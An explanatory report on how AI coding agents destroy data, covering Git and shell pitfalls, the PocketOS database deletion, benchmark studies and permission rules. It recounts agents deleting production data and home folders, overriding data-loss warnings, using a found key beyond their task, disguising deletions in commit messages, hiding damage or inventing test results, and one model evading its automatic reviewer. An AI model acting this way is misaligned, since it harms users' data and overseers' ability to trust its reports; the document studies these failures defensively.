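Git keeps its records in a hidden folder called `.git`, usually inside the project. A file's content normally gets there through `git add`, which saves a copy of the file as it is then and lists it in the index for the next commit. Developers call this staging the file. `git commit` then records everything in the index as a new version of the project. A branch, such as `main`, is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work.

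An edit that nobody has staged or committed normally exists only in the working folder. So does an untracked file, meaning one that nobody has added to Git. In most projects, Git also ignores certain files, typically `.env`, `node_modules` and any local database, so it usually has no copy of them.

Git doesn't immediately delete unused saved content. Its local reflog records the commits each branch has pointed to. By default, an entry lasts 90 days, or 30 days if its commit is no longer part of the branch. Content that no branch, index or log entry leads to stays until Git's garbage collection removes it. By default, garbage collection keeps anything Git wrote in the past two weeks, and it runs only occasionally, so the content often survives longer. But `git gc --prune=now` removes such content immediately, and an agent cleaning up after its own mistake could easily run that command.

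### One project, four files

Suppose the web shop's last commit changed `cart.js`, and nobody has touched the file since. The developer has edited `discount.js` and staged the edit, edited `mail.js` without staging it, and created `notes.txt` without adding it to Git. The table shows what each command would do if an agent then ran it in the project's main folder. `HEAD` means the current commit, and `HEAD~1` means the one before it.

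| Command | Committed `cart.js` | Staged edit to `discount.js` | Unstaged edit to `mail.js` | Untracked `notes.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore .` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lost | Unchanged |
| `git checkout HEAD -- .` | Unchanged | Removed, recoverable | Lost | Unchanged |
| `git reset --hard` | Unchanged | Removed, recoverable | Lost | Unchanged |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | Older version, newer one recoverable | Removed, recoverable | Lost | Unchanged |
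| `git clean -f` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lost |
| `git stash`, then `git stash drop` | Unchanged | Removed, recoverable | Removed, recoverable | Unchanged |
| `git push --force` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

`git restore .` replaces the files in the working folder with the versions in the index. Git never had a copy of the edit to `mail.js`, so the developer could recover it only from a backup or a text editor's undo history. Adding `--staged` makes the command much safer because it changes only the index.

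`git checkout` has two uses. `git checkout main` switches to the branch `main` and fails if that would overwrite uncommitted edits, but `git checkout HEAD -- .` overwrites them without checking. Git's developers introduced `git switch` and `git restore` in 2019 to separate the two uses, but the old command still works and many tutorials still use it.

The staged edit to `discount.js` survives a checkout or a hard reset because `git add` had already saved a copy. `git fsck --lost-found` puts such copies in a folder but names them with long strings of letters and digits instead of their file names, so someone has to search through them. If the developer had kept editing `discount.js` after staging it, the later changes would be lost.

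`git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to all tracked files and can also move the branch to another commit. `git reset --hard HEAD~1` removes the last commit from the branch. The reflog still lists that commit, normally for at least 30 days, so the developer can recover the newer `cart.js` from it. Returning to that commit doesn't bring back the uncommitted edit to `mail.js`. A hard reset usually leaves untracked files alone, but it deletes any that are in the way of a file Git has to write.

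`git clean -f` deletes untracked files, and Git has no copy of them. Adding `-d` includes untracked folders, and adding `-x` includes ignored files. Developers often use `git clean -fdx` to get a fresh build, but it also deletes the `.env` file and any local database inside the project.

`git stash` saves uncommitted edits in a hidden commit and removes them from the working files, and `git stash drop` deletes the saved entry. Stashing and dropping an edit is safer than discarding it with `git restore`, because `git fsck` can still find the dropped commit until garbage collection removes it. The two-week period before removal starts when Git last wrote the content, not when the stash was dropped, so an old stash may disappear sooner than the developer expects.

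A force push can remove other people's commits from a shared server, even though it changes none of the four files. Git normally refuses to push a branch if the server's version has commits that the local one lacks, but `--force` overrides the refusal. If a colleague pushed a payment fix this morning and the agent then force-pushes an older line of work, the fix is no longer on the server's branch, although it probably survives on the colleague's computer. The agent's machine has the fix only if someone fetched it there before the force push. The server may also keep it for a while, but how long and who can access it depend on the hosting company. After a force push, Git prints the start of the replaced commit's identifier, which is worth saving.

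### Reports of work lost through Git

Agents do seem to destroy uncommitted work this way. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (yurukusa) lists three reports to Anthropic between 25 April and 8 May 2026. Such reports can be wrong about the cause. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) relayed a user's claim that Claude Code was running a hard reset every ten minutes. The reflog contained at least 95 resets at exact ten-minute intervals, but the user later traced them to a tool of their own running in the background. A reflog shows when a branch moved and under which user's name, but not which program moved it.

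A commit that deletes files can also look more or less serious than it is. In spikelab's *claude code ate my repo*, a project with 876 tracked files lost its index. An automatic script then staged the one file Claude had just edited, which created a new index containing only that file, and another script committed it. Git therefore recorded the other 875 files as deleted. An AI tool that wrote the commit messages described this as "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files." The files were recoverable because the previous commit still listed all 876, but the message made the accident look like routine tidying, so a reader would have had no reason to recover them.

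### When the shell changes what a command deletes

`rm` deletes files without moving them to the Trash, and Git can restore only the ones it has saved. An agent can also delete the wrong file, because the shell rewrites parts of a command before running it and may pass `rm` a different name from the one the agent wrote.

The character `~` means the user's home folder. If a user named Anna runs `rm -rf ~` on a Mac, the shell replaces `~` with `/Users/anna`, and `rm` deletes everything it can in that folder. The `-r` option makes `rm` include subfolders, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation.

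A folder can also be named `~`. This typically happens when a program receives a path such as `~/cache` that no shell has expanded, and creates a `~` folder inside the project. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code had created such a folder by mistake. The agent later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, and the shell expanded `~` to the user's home folder. Either `rm -rf ./~` or `rm -rf '~'` would have removed only the stray folder.

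This mistake is easy to make because the clean-up itself was sensible. A listing of the project would have shown a folder called `~` that didn't belong there, and the agent used that exact name.

A better-known case followed in December 2025. According to a copy of the original Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names were plausible targets, but `~/` is the user's home folder. Nobody has established why the agent included it. Perhaps the repository also contained a stray folder called `~`.

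The extent of the loss is less certain than later retellings suggest. Docker lists many things the user lost and says none of them were recoverable. But much of that list matches one in the post itself, where Claude explained what the command would wipe out. At that point, the user was still trying to find out whether the damage was reversible.

Variables can cause the same trouble. If a script contains `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` and `OUT` has no value, the shell expands the path to everything at the top level of the disk. In August 2026 a developer lost a 700 GB home folder while Claude was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which presumably means that two parts of the code used the same variable name for different folders.

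A stray space can be just as bad. `rm *.log` deletes the log files in a folder, but `rm * .log` deletes all the ordinary files in the folder and then tries to delete one called `.log`. For simple commands like these, putting `echo` in front prints the expanded command without deleting anything.

### Links that lead out of the folder

A command can also target the right folder and still delete files elsewhere. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another location, and Windows has a similar link for folders, called a junction. Opening a junction shows the files at the other location as though they were inside the folder. When `rm -r` finds a symbolic link inside a folder, it safely removes the link and leaves the target alone. But a script that lists files in every subfolder may follow the links and delete the files at the other location.

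This is apparently how Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in September 2026. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) is the fullest account and follows the developer's own analysis on Reddit. The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

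The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that first deleted the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The run took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, so nobody could realistically have noticed and stopped it in time. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but by then the script had finished.

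The script also deleted files inside `.git`. Everything Git can restore comes from that folder, so a deletion that reaches it can destroy both the project and its history. Git packs much of its older content into a few large files, so losing one can damage many versions. The developer hadn't kept an up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable, while Antipov says only that the deletion damaged it.

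The developer has since deleted the Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the losses. The figures are consistent, though, and the mechanism is ordinary. The agent could have discovered the problem by counting the files in the old mirror twice, once following the junctions and once ignoring them. If the developer's figures are right, the first count would have been more than seven times the second.

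Relocated folders may also have contributed to a loss in OpenAI's Codex app. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that Codex wiped about 240 GB from a Downloads folder and elsewhere on drive D. The user had mapped several personal folders from drive C to D, then asked the agent to move some downloaded source code the same way.

### The PocketOS case

When Git has no copy and the local files are gone, recovery may depend on someone else's backup. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 and recovered it from a copy that neither its founder nor the agent seems to have known about.

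In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, company founder Crane describes an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that found mismatched credentials during a routine task in the staging environment. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it allowed any action in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.

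Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a model can produce a plausible apology for almost anything when asked for one. But the mistake is easy to believe, because the request contained only the volume's ID. Neither the agent nor a reviewer could have told from the request that the volume belonged to production.

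The volume's backups seemed to be gone too. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct reservations from Stripe payments, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't said whether it could recover the data.

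The deletion could be undone. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events like hardware failure, even if a customer has set up no backups. The request had also deleted the backups' entries, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard.

Crane and Railway's chief executive both told Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*) that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once the two were in touch. A Railway employee blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought someone else was already handling the request (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

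### What PocketOS got back

Published accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Chandler writes that PocketOS had to rely on the three-month-old backup and had significant gaps, but also quotes Railway as saying it restored the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident list, records significant data loss and no recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says Railway restored the data "apparently in full".

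These accounts mostly describe different moments. PocketOS first restored the old backup, which left three months of bookings missing, and Crane's post dates from then. Railway later recovered the newer data, so stories that end with the three-month-old backup are out of date. Leib says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware dates the announcement to Monday, 27 April, probably because of a time difference.

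Whether the data was recovered "in full" is harder to confirm. Neither Crane nor Railway seems to have published the age of the disaster backup, so a few hours of bookings from before the deletion could still be missing. PocketOS presumably also had to merge the recovered data with what its customers had entered over the weekend. The recovery couldn't undo that Saturday's work or the trouble at the rental counters.

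### Relying on someone else's copy

Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, so the same deletion would have been easy to reverse if someone had made it there. The request the agent used in April deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added a delay to that request, so such a deletion may now be reversible for two days.

Other people have also recovered data from copies kept by a company. Chandler describes how a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database, and AWS restored it within 24 hours after the founder upgraded to a more expensive support plan. Docker recounts how Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, deleted 15 years of family photos without moving them to the Trash. The owner got them back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

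But an agent can't count on this. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same `volumeDelete` request by mistake and lost production data. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent, without mentioning disaster backups. Perhaps Railway had no usable copy, or nobody looked for one.

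A third customer asked for a disaster backup after reading about PocketOS, and didn't get one. This customer had lost tables to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, an SQL command that deletes a group of tables and anything that depends on them. The reply in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explains that the safeguards that saved PocketOS applied to deleting a volume, not to running a command inside a database on an intact volume. The customer had copied the damaged database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to rebuild the data from PostgreSQL's log of changes.

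## Why do agents take these commands for harmless?

An agent that runs a destructive command may have misunderstood what the command does. It may have understood the command but been wrong about which database or folder it would act on. Or it may have recognized the danger and gone ahead anyway.

Suppose the web shop's agent runs `npm test` and empties the production database. The agent made an effect error if it thought the tests only did arithmetic. It made a target error if it knew that the tests empty a database but thought that database was a practice copy. If it had seen the production address and ran the tests anyway, it took a knowing risk. The three cases need different remedies. Better documentation can prevent an effect error, but it doesn't tell the agent which database `.env` points to. It is also unlikely to stop an agent that takes a knowing risk, because that agent already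 has the information.

### Which error explains which accident

The Wisp case is the clearest example of an effect error, because Wisp has notes the agent wrote before the wipe, in which it called the checks read-only. The agent that ran `rm -rf ~` to remove a stray folder made a target error. It knew that `rm` deletes things but was wrong about which folder `~` meant. The PocketOS agent also described a target error, but only in an explanation it gave afterwards.

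Some cases could be called a mistake about either what a command does or where it does it. The agent that deleted 48,218 files through Windows junctions, for example, chose the right folder, but its script followed those links out of the folder.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped users' home folders in "a handful" of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home folder's location, while setting up a temporary folder, and ended up deleting the real home folder. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake", which would make it a target error. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes it as capable of finding alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking the user, which sounds more like a knowing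 risk.

Cases where an agent knew a command was risky and ran it anyway are the hardest to identify from outside. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which used interpretability methods (ways of reading a model's internal activity) on Claude Mythos 5. The June 2026 system card says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them." This shows that such cases occur, but not whether any particular accident was one of them.

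The Replit agent deleted a database after being told to touch nothing. It may have ignored the instruction, but agents can also lose instructions during a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an instruction. In 38 of those cases it ignored an instruction it still had, and in 28, including some of the same cases, the agent program had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a related problem, in which instructions lose their influence as a session goes on. Bui's agent, OpenDev, therefore repeats them as reminders when they become relevant.

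*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of causes, based on running 13 models through 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 47.7% of the harmful runs, obeying malicious instructions hidden in the project for 25.4%, and going along with a harmful operation for 25.1%. Misunderstanding could include mistakes about what a command does as well as what it acts on, and a model that goes along with a harmful operation may not have recognized the harm.

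### How a change to one field dropped 87 tables

A user asked an agent to change one field, and it dropped 87 production tables. According to Madden, the agent had first overridden a warning. The database tool didn't check which database `.env` pointed at.

Madden attributes the mistake to the error message, which showed the agent how to get past the warning. When a database tool needs confirmation but no person is there to type "yes", it typically stops and prints the option that skips the question. One of Madden's examples reads, "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". A developer who sees this can stop to think about which database is connected, but an agent trying to make the command succeed may treat adding the flag as the next step.

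It isn't clear which error this was. If the agent saw a message like that one, it almost certainly knew the command might destroy data. It may have made a target error, thinking the database was a development one whose data could safely be lost. Or it may have known that the database was live. Madden links to a bug report about Claude Code but doesn't name the database tool or quote the agent's reasoning before the command, so the account fits either explanation.

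### Names that sound harmless

Wisp attributed its accident partly to the word "diff". This is plausible because a model learns what a command does largely from text in which the command's name appears beside its usual result. File names can mislead agents in the same way. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`. The name `.env.old` suggests a leftover, but the file held the only copy of the production credentials, and three of the four agents deleted it.

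The command's name can't explain all of this, though, because Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted every file in the folder, including `README.md`. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give agents the same destructive command under a harmless name and an alarming one.

### Habits from disposable environments

Much documentation assumes that the reader's database can be lost without harm. Madden cites `prisma db push`, which Prisma intended for development but an agent can mistake for a good way to update a live database. A model that has seen hundreds of such examples may learn the command without learning when it is safe. Outsiders can't easily check this because AI companies don't publish their training data.

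Instructions written for agents can encourage the same habit. Anthropic's sample prompt, for example, lists "editing files or running tests" among local, reversible actions. Tests fit that description if they only calculate, or if they can write only to databases and folders that exist for that run and can't reach any live keys. The tests at Access Proof didn't fit it, because they picked up a live Stripe key. It would be safer to add that the agent should check which addresses and keys the tests will load before it runs them for the first time.

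An agent can also form such a habit from a single exchange. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file the user had added to a development machine that morning. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note for later sessions that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions".

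Later, the user asks the agent to remove an unreliable step that reapplies an access policy to stored data. Without the note, the agent acted unsafely in none of ten runs, and in the quoted run it warned that removing the step could leave the data less protected. The paper argues that a note like this makes the agent skip the question, although the user had said only that one file on a development machine wasn't worth asking about.

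### Facts the agent never looked up

Many of the accidents would not have happened if the agent had checked one fact, such as which database an address belonged to. Agents seem to act on such facts when they have them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent which files each command changed, then gave agents 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight of the tasks, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, they took the changes to be part of the task.

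Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the request for each of 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Within each task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same. They tested five combinations of agent program and model, using fairly small or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

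When the request named its target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request was as vague as "the old one" and several objects fit, it did so in 8.6% of such runs and touched a wrong object in 75.1%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They could not have learned which object the user meant by inspecting the project further, so they needed to ask.

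Ji and colleagues also changed some requests so that the same operation affected a shared or production system. The agents acted in 64.0% of these runs, compared with 65.5% for contained systems. This suggests that ignorance doesn't fully explain the problem, because the agents acted almost as often despite a sign of higher stakes. But a clear request to change production can be proper, so acting on it isn't always a mistake. It is more worrying that when the agents did act, they were no more accurate when the stakes were higher.

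In 241 tasks, Hu and colleagues put warnings in the project itself, for example in a README file or a code comment. The models did harm in 82.5% of the counted runs, which exclude runs where a model did no harm but failed or refused without good reason. The models may not have opened the file with the warning, or may have read it and carried on.

Agents go beyond their task less often when the request states its limits. Qu and colleagues tested 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. The benefit was probably unusually large in these scenarios. With another model, GLM-4.6, the paragraph lowered the rate by 17.1 percentage points here but by only 2.6 in a larger, more varied set.

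### Pressure to finish

Madden writes that an agent's goal is "a green exit code", meaning a command that reports success. Ji and colleagues suggest that training which rewards finished tasks teaches models to act when they should hesitate. Both are conjectures with some supporting evidence. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Measuring how much the pressure to finish contributes would require a comparison with easy tasks, but the result shows that a newer model can face the same pressure without exceeding its authority.

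Trying to satisfy every part of a request can also cause damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a script that appends one file to another and numbers the lines, without adding the same text again if run twice. The agent's script met this last requirement by emptying the source file after copying it, so that a second run would have nothing to add. The user had never asked to change that file.

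### How often agents cause damage in tests

That request comes from a benchmark designed to find harm that an ordinary test would miss. Chen and colleagues started with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks. A model made small changes to each request until an agent passed the task's original test but also did specific damage that a second test could detect. They found 1,046 such cases and kept the 150 that two judging models rated highest. The approach builds on *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which repeatedly reworded harmless requests until an agent did harm.

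They then gave these 150 tasks to four stronger models that had not been used to select them. The models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task but did harm in 50.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 72.0%. Human reviewers judged 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid, so perhaps one task in six is unfair to the agent.

*SNARE* (2026) ran four coding agents with five models on harmless requests, 10,000 runs in all. The table compares results from five benchmarks.

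| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent did harm or exceeded its task | Why ordinary work should go better |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.2%, counting only completed tasks | Every task had already led a weaker model to do harm |
| Ji and colleagues | 27.0% to 46.3%, depending on the agent and model | 30 of the 32 wordings leave something unclear |
| Hu and colleagues, tasks with no attacker or warning | 68.3% | Every task offers a harmful shortcut |
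| Qu and colleagues | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent and model | Every scenario contains a trap |
| *SNARE* | 19.51% | The method favoured scenarios that had already caused trouble |

These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to do damage on a normal working day, because each study was designed to find problems. They also count different things. In Qu and colleagues' study, an agent can exceed the task merely by reading a sensitive file, and when people rechecked 50 of the runs, they agreed with only about three quarters of the violations the automatic rules had flagged.

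The results are more useful for comparisons within a study. Ji and colleagues mainly report that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, counting only runs in which the agent acted. An agent that often stopped to ask could therefore have a high rate and still do less damage overall. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%. DeepSeek-v4, run in the agent program OpenCode, asked a question in 1.7% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 46.3%.

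The companies' own tests suggest that the newest models are improving. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as losing data, in realistic office and browsing work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* summarizes another test from the card, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks. Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Sol tried to get around the automatic reviewer of its actions 5% of the time, and Astra never did.

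Newer models don't always behave better. In Anthropic's general tests of behaviour, Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Good results on "agentic safety" may also have little to do with accidents. In Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the summary under that heading covers malicious use, influence campaigns and attacks through hidden instructions, all of which involve someone with bad intentions.

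### What an agent's confession is worth

After an accident, users often ask the agent why it ran the command. The model answers by writing a likely continuation of the conversation. It can reread its commands, their output and any reasoning it wrote down, but it has no other record of how it chose a command. Users also tend to phrase the question as if the agent was at fault, which makes a confession a likely reply whatever happened.

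In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a thread on Cursor's forum, an agent lists its "critical failures". It says it mistook a simple error for a problem with the database's structure, when the program was really passing text to fields that required a special kind of identifier. A developer can check that in the code, but nobody can check the agent's other claim, that it put fixing the structure ahead of preserving the user's data. That claim may just restate what the agent did as a motive.

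Sometimes the agent's later admission is nearly the only evidence. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to help with an administrator login. The agent couldn't connect to the database, the user stopped the command, and the user then found that all the data was gone. The agent said it had tried to reset the password and had accidentally deleted every table. That would be an effect error if true, but the post includes neither the command nor anything the agent wrote before running it.

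Agents also often fail to report the damage. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. It apologized in 21% and made false statements, such as invented test results, in the other 11%. The researchers call these statements lies, but they could also be mistakes.

What an agent wrote before running the command, as in the Wisp case, is better evidence because the agent didn't yet know that anything would go wrong. But even this may leave out what drove the choice. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stresses the need to check models not only by reading their written reasoning but in other ways too.

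### Is the agent or the tool to blame?

Madden argues that these accidents "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Database tools have long been designed for users who know what they are doing. Older versions of Prisma even suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, whenever the database was in a state they couldn't handle. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did the same. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma without that command, but other accidents support the argument. The Railway user who gave Prisma the production address as the shadow address didn't mention an agent, and Deleu wiped a staging database with a test run in 2017.

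The harm a command does also depends on what the agent can access. Madden concedes that giving an agent production credentials is bad practice but says many developers do it anyway because it is convenient. If the agent in the 87-table case had only had the password for a test database, it could have made the same mistake without harming any customers.

The software around the model also makes a large difference. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent program that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, although the figures leave out its runs that timed out. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent program contributed to the problem in 218 of their 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review of commands in 105, with many reports counted more than once.

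These results only partly support Madden's argument, because Madden mainly blames database tools and the studies are about agent programs. The model also matters, which suggests that tools aren't the whole explanation. When both ran in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its task more than twice as often as MiniMax-M2.7, which did so in 11.8% of runs.

Dangerous defaults in tools seem to create the opportunity for these mistakes, and models seem to differ in how often they make them. It is unknown whether agents make them more often than people do, because none of these benchmarks includes results for human programmers on the same tasks. A programmer might well have emptied the second file too.

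Incident reports can't settle this either, because people don't report safe runs. Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, more than any other product, but that may only be because more people use it.

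## Can permission rules tell safe commands from unsafe ones?

Developers can't rely on an agent to recognize every dangerous command, so the program around the agent usually checks each command before running it. A permission rule determines whether the program runs the command, asks for approval or refuses. The rule may depend on the command's name, its arguments, a label from the tool's maker or another model's assessment.

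Suppose the web shop's agent proposes these three commands:

- `npm test`, while `.env` lists the production database. The tests' set-up code will empty it.
- `npx prisma migrate diff`, with production as the shadow database, as in the Wisp case. Prisma will wipe production.
- `rm -rf build`, where the folder contains only generated files. This does no harm.

A good permission system would stop the first two and allow the third. Going by the wording alone, many people would do the opposite.

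### Lists of allowed commands

The simplest permission system is a list of commands that an agent can run without approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in list includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and read-only forms of Git commands, and users can add their own. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text.

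Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, checks each command against patterns. The sample settings in Zed's *Tool Permissions* approve anything that begins with `npm install`, `npm test` or `npm run`, and require confirmation for most other shell commands. With these settings, `npm test` would empty the production database without a prompt, while the harmless `rm -rf build` would need confirmation. So would `migrate diff`, but only because it isn't on the list. The `npm run` pattern covers every script the project defines, including a seed script that replaces the customer records.

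An approval can also outlast the conditions that made it sensible. Claude Code saves a "don't ask again" answer for the whole repository, including its worktrees. At Wisp, the production address was in the `.env` file of a worktree. If a developer had given that answer for `npm test` in the main folder, where `.env` listed a practice database, the approval would also have applied in a worktree like that one.

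Lists of forbidden commands work well for the few commands that are almost never right. Zed blocks recursive deletion of the whole disk, the home folder, the current folder and its parent, regardless of the user's settings. This rule would have stopped the agent that ran `rm -rf ~` to remove a stray folder. But Zed has no other built-in rules, and nobody could list every destructive command in advance.

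Users often write very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python`.

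### Rules that read the arguments

A more careful rule takes into account the rest of the command. Claude Code normally runs `find` without asking, but asks if the command includes `-delete` or `-exec`. It splits a line such as `cd packages && npm test` into parts and runs it without asking only if every part qualifies. It also asks before running Git in a different folder, because that folder may contain scripts that Git runs automatically. If it can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only.

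A rule for `migrate diff` could compare the two database addresses and block the command if they were the same. That would have stopped Wisp's command, but not the Railway user's, which contained only one database address. A rule that allowed only known throwaway databases as the shadow database would have stopped both. But in Prisma 7 the addresses have moved to a configuration file, so the command contains nothing to compare.

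`npm test` has no arguments in any version for a permission rule to check. A developer could allow exactly `rm -rf build`, but that rule would become unsafe if a colleague put a hand-written settings file in the folder, because the command would delete it.

Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and warns that a rule against a command isn't a security boundary around the program. There are many ways to write the same operation, and a rule matches only the command's text.

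### Why the text of a command cannot settle its effect

The effect of `npm test` depends on the project's test script and on the settings and credentials it picks up, none of which appear in the command. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

A checker could open those files too. For the web shop, it could find the set-up code that empties the tables, look up the database's address in `.env` and refuse to run the command. This would prevent many accidents, but no checker can do it correctly for every program.

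Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. In symbols, let φₑ be the function that program number *e* computes, and let *C* be a set containing some but not all computable functions. No algorithm can decide for every *e* whether φₑ is in *C*.

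Deleting a table is a side effect and not part of a computed function, but much the same argument applies:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the `orders` table.
2. Take any program *P* that only calculates, and write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the table.
3. The new program deletes the table if *P* eventually finishes, and never does if *P* runs forever.
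4. The checker could therefore tell whether any such *P* will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

A checker can still be useful despite the theorem. It can be right about most ordinary commands, or ask a person whenever its analysis fails, but it can't always answer and always be right. The theorem has little to do with the accidents described so far, because anyone who knew Prisma's shadow option and the value of `$PROD` could have predicted what Wisp's command would do. A sandbox avoids much of the problem by limiting what a program can reach, so nobody has to predict what it will do.

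### Labels supplied by the tool's maker

Agents also use tools that aren't shell commands, such as a function that deletes a note. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A tool's maker can label it as read-only or destructive, and the program that runs the agent can use the label to decide whether to ask the user before running the tool.

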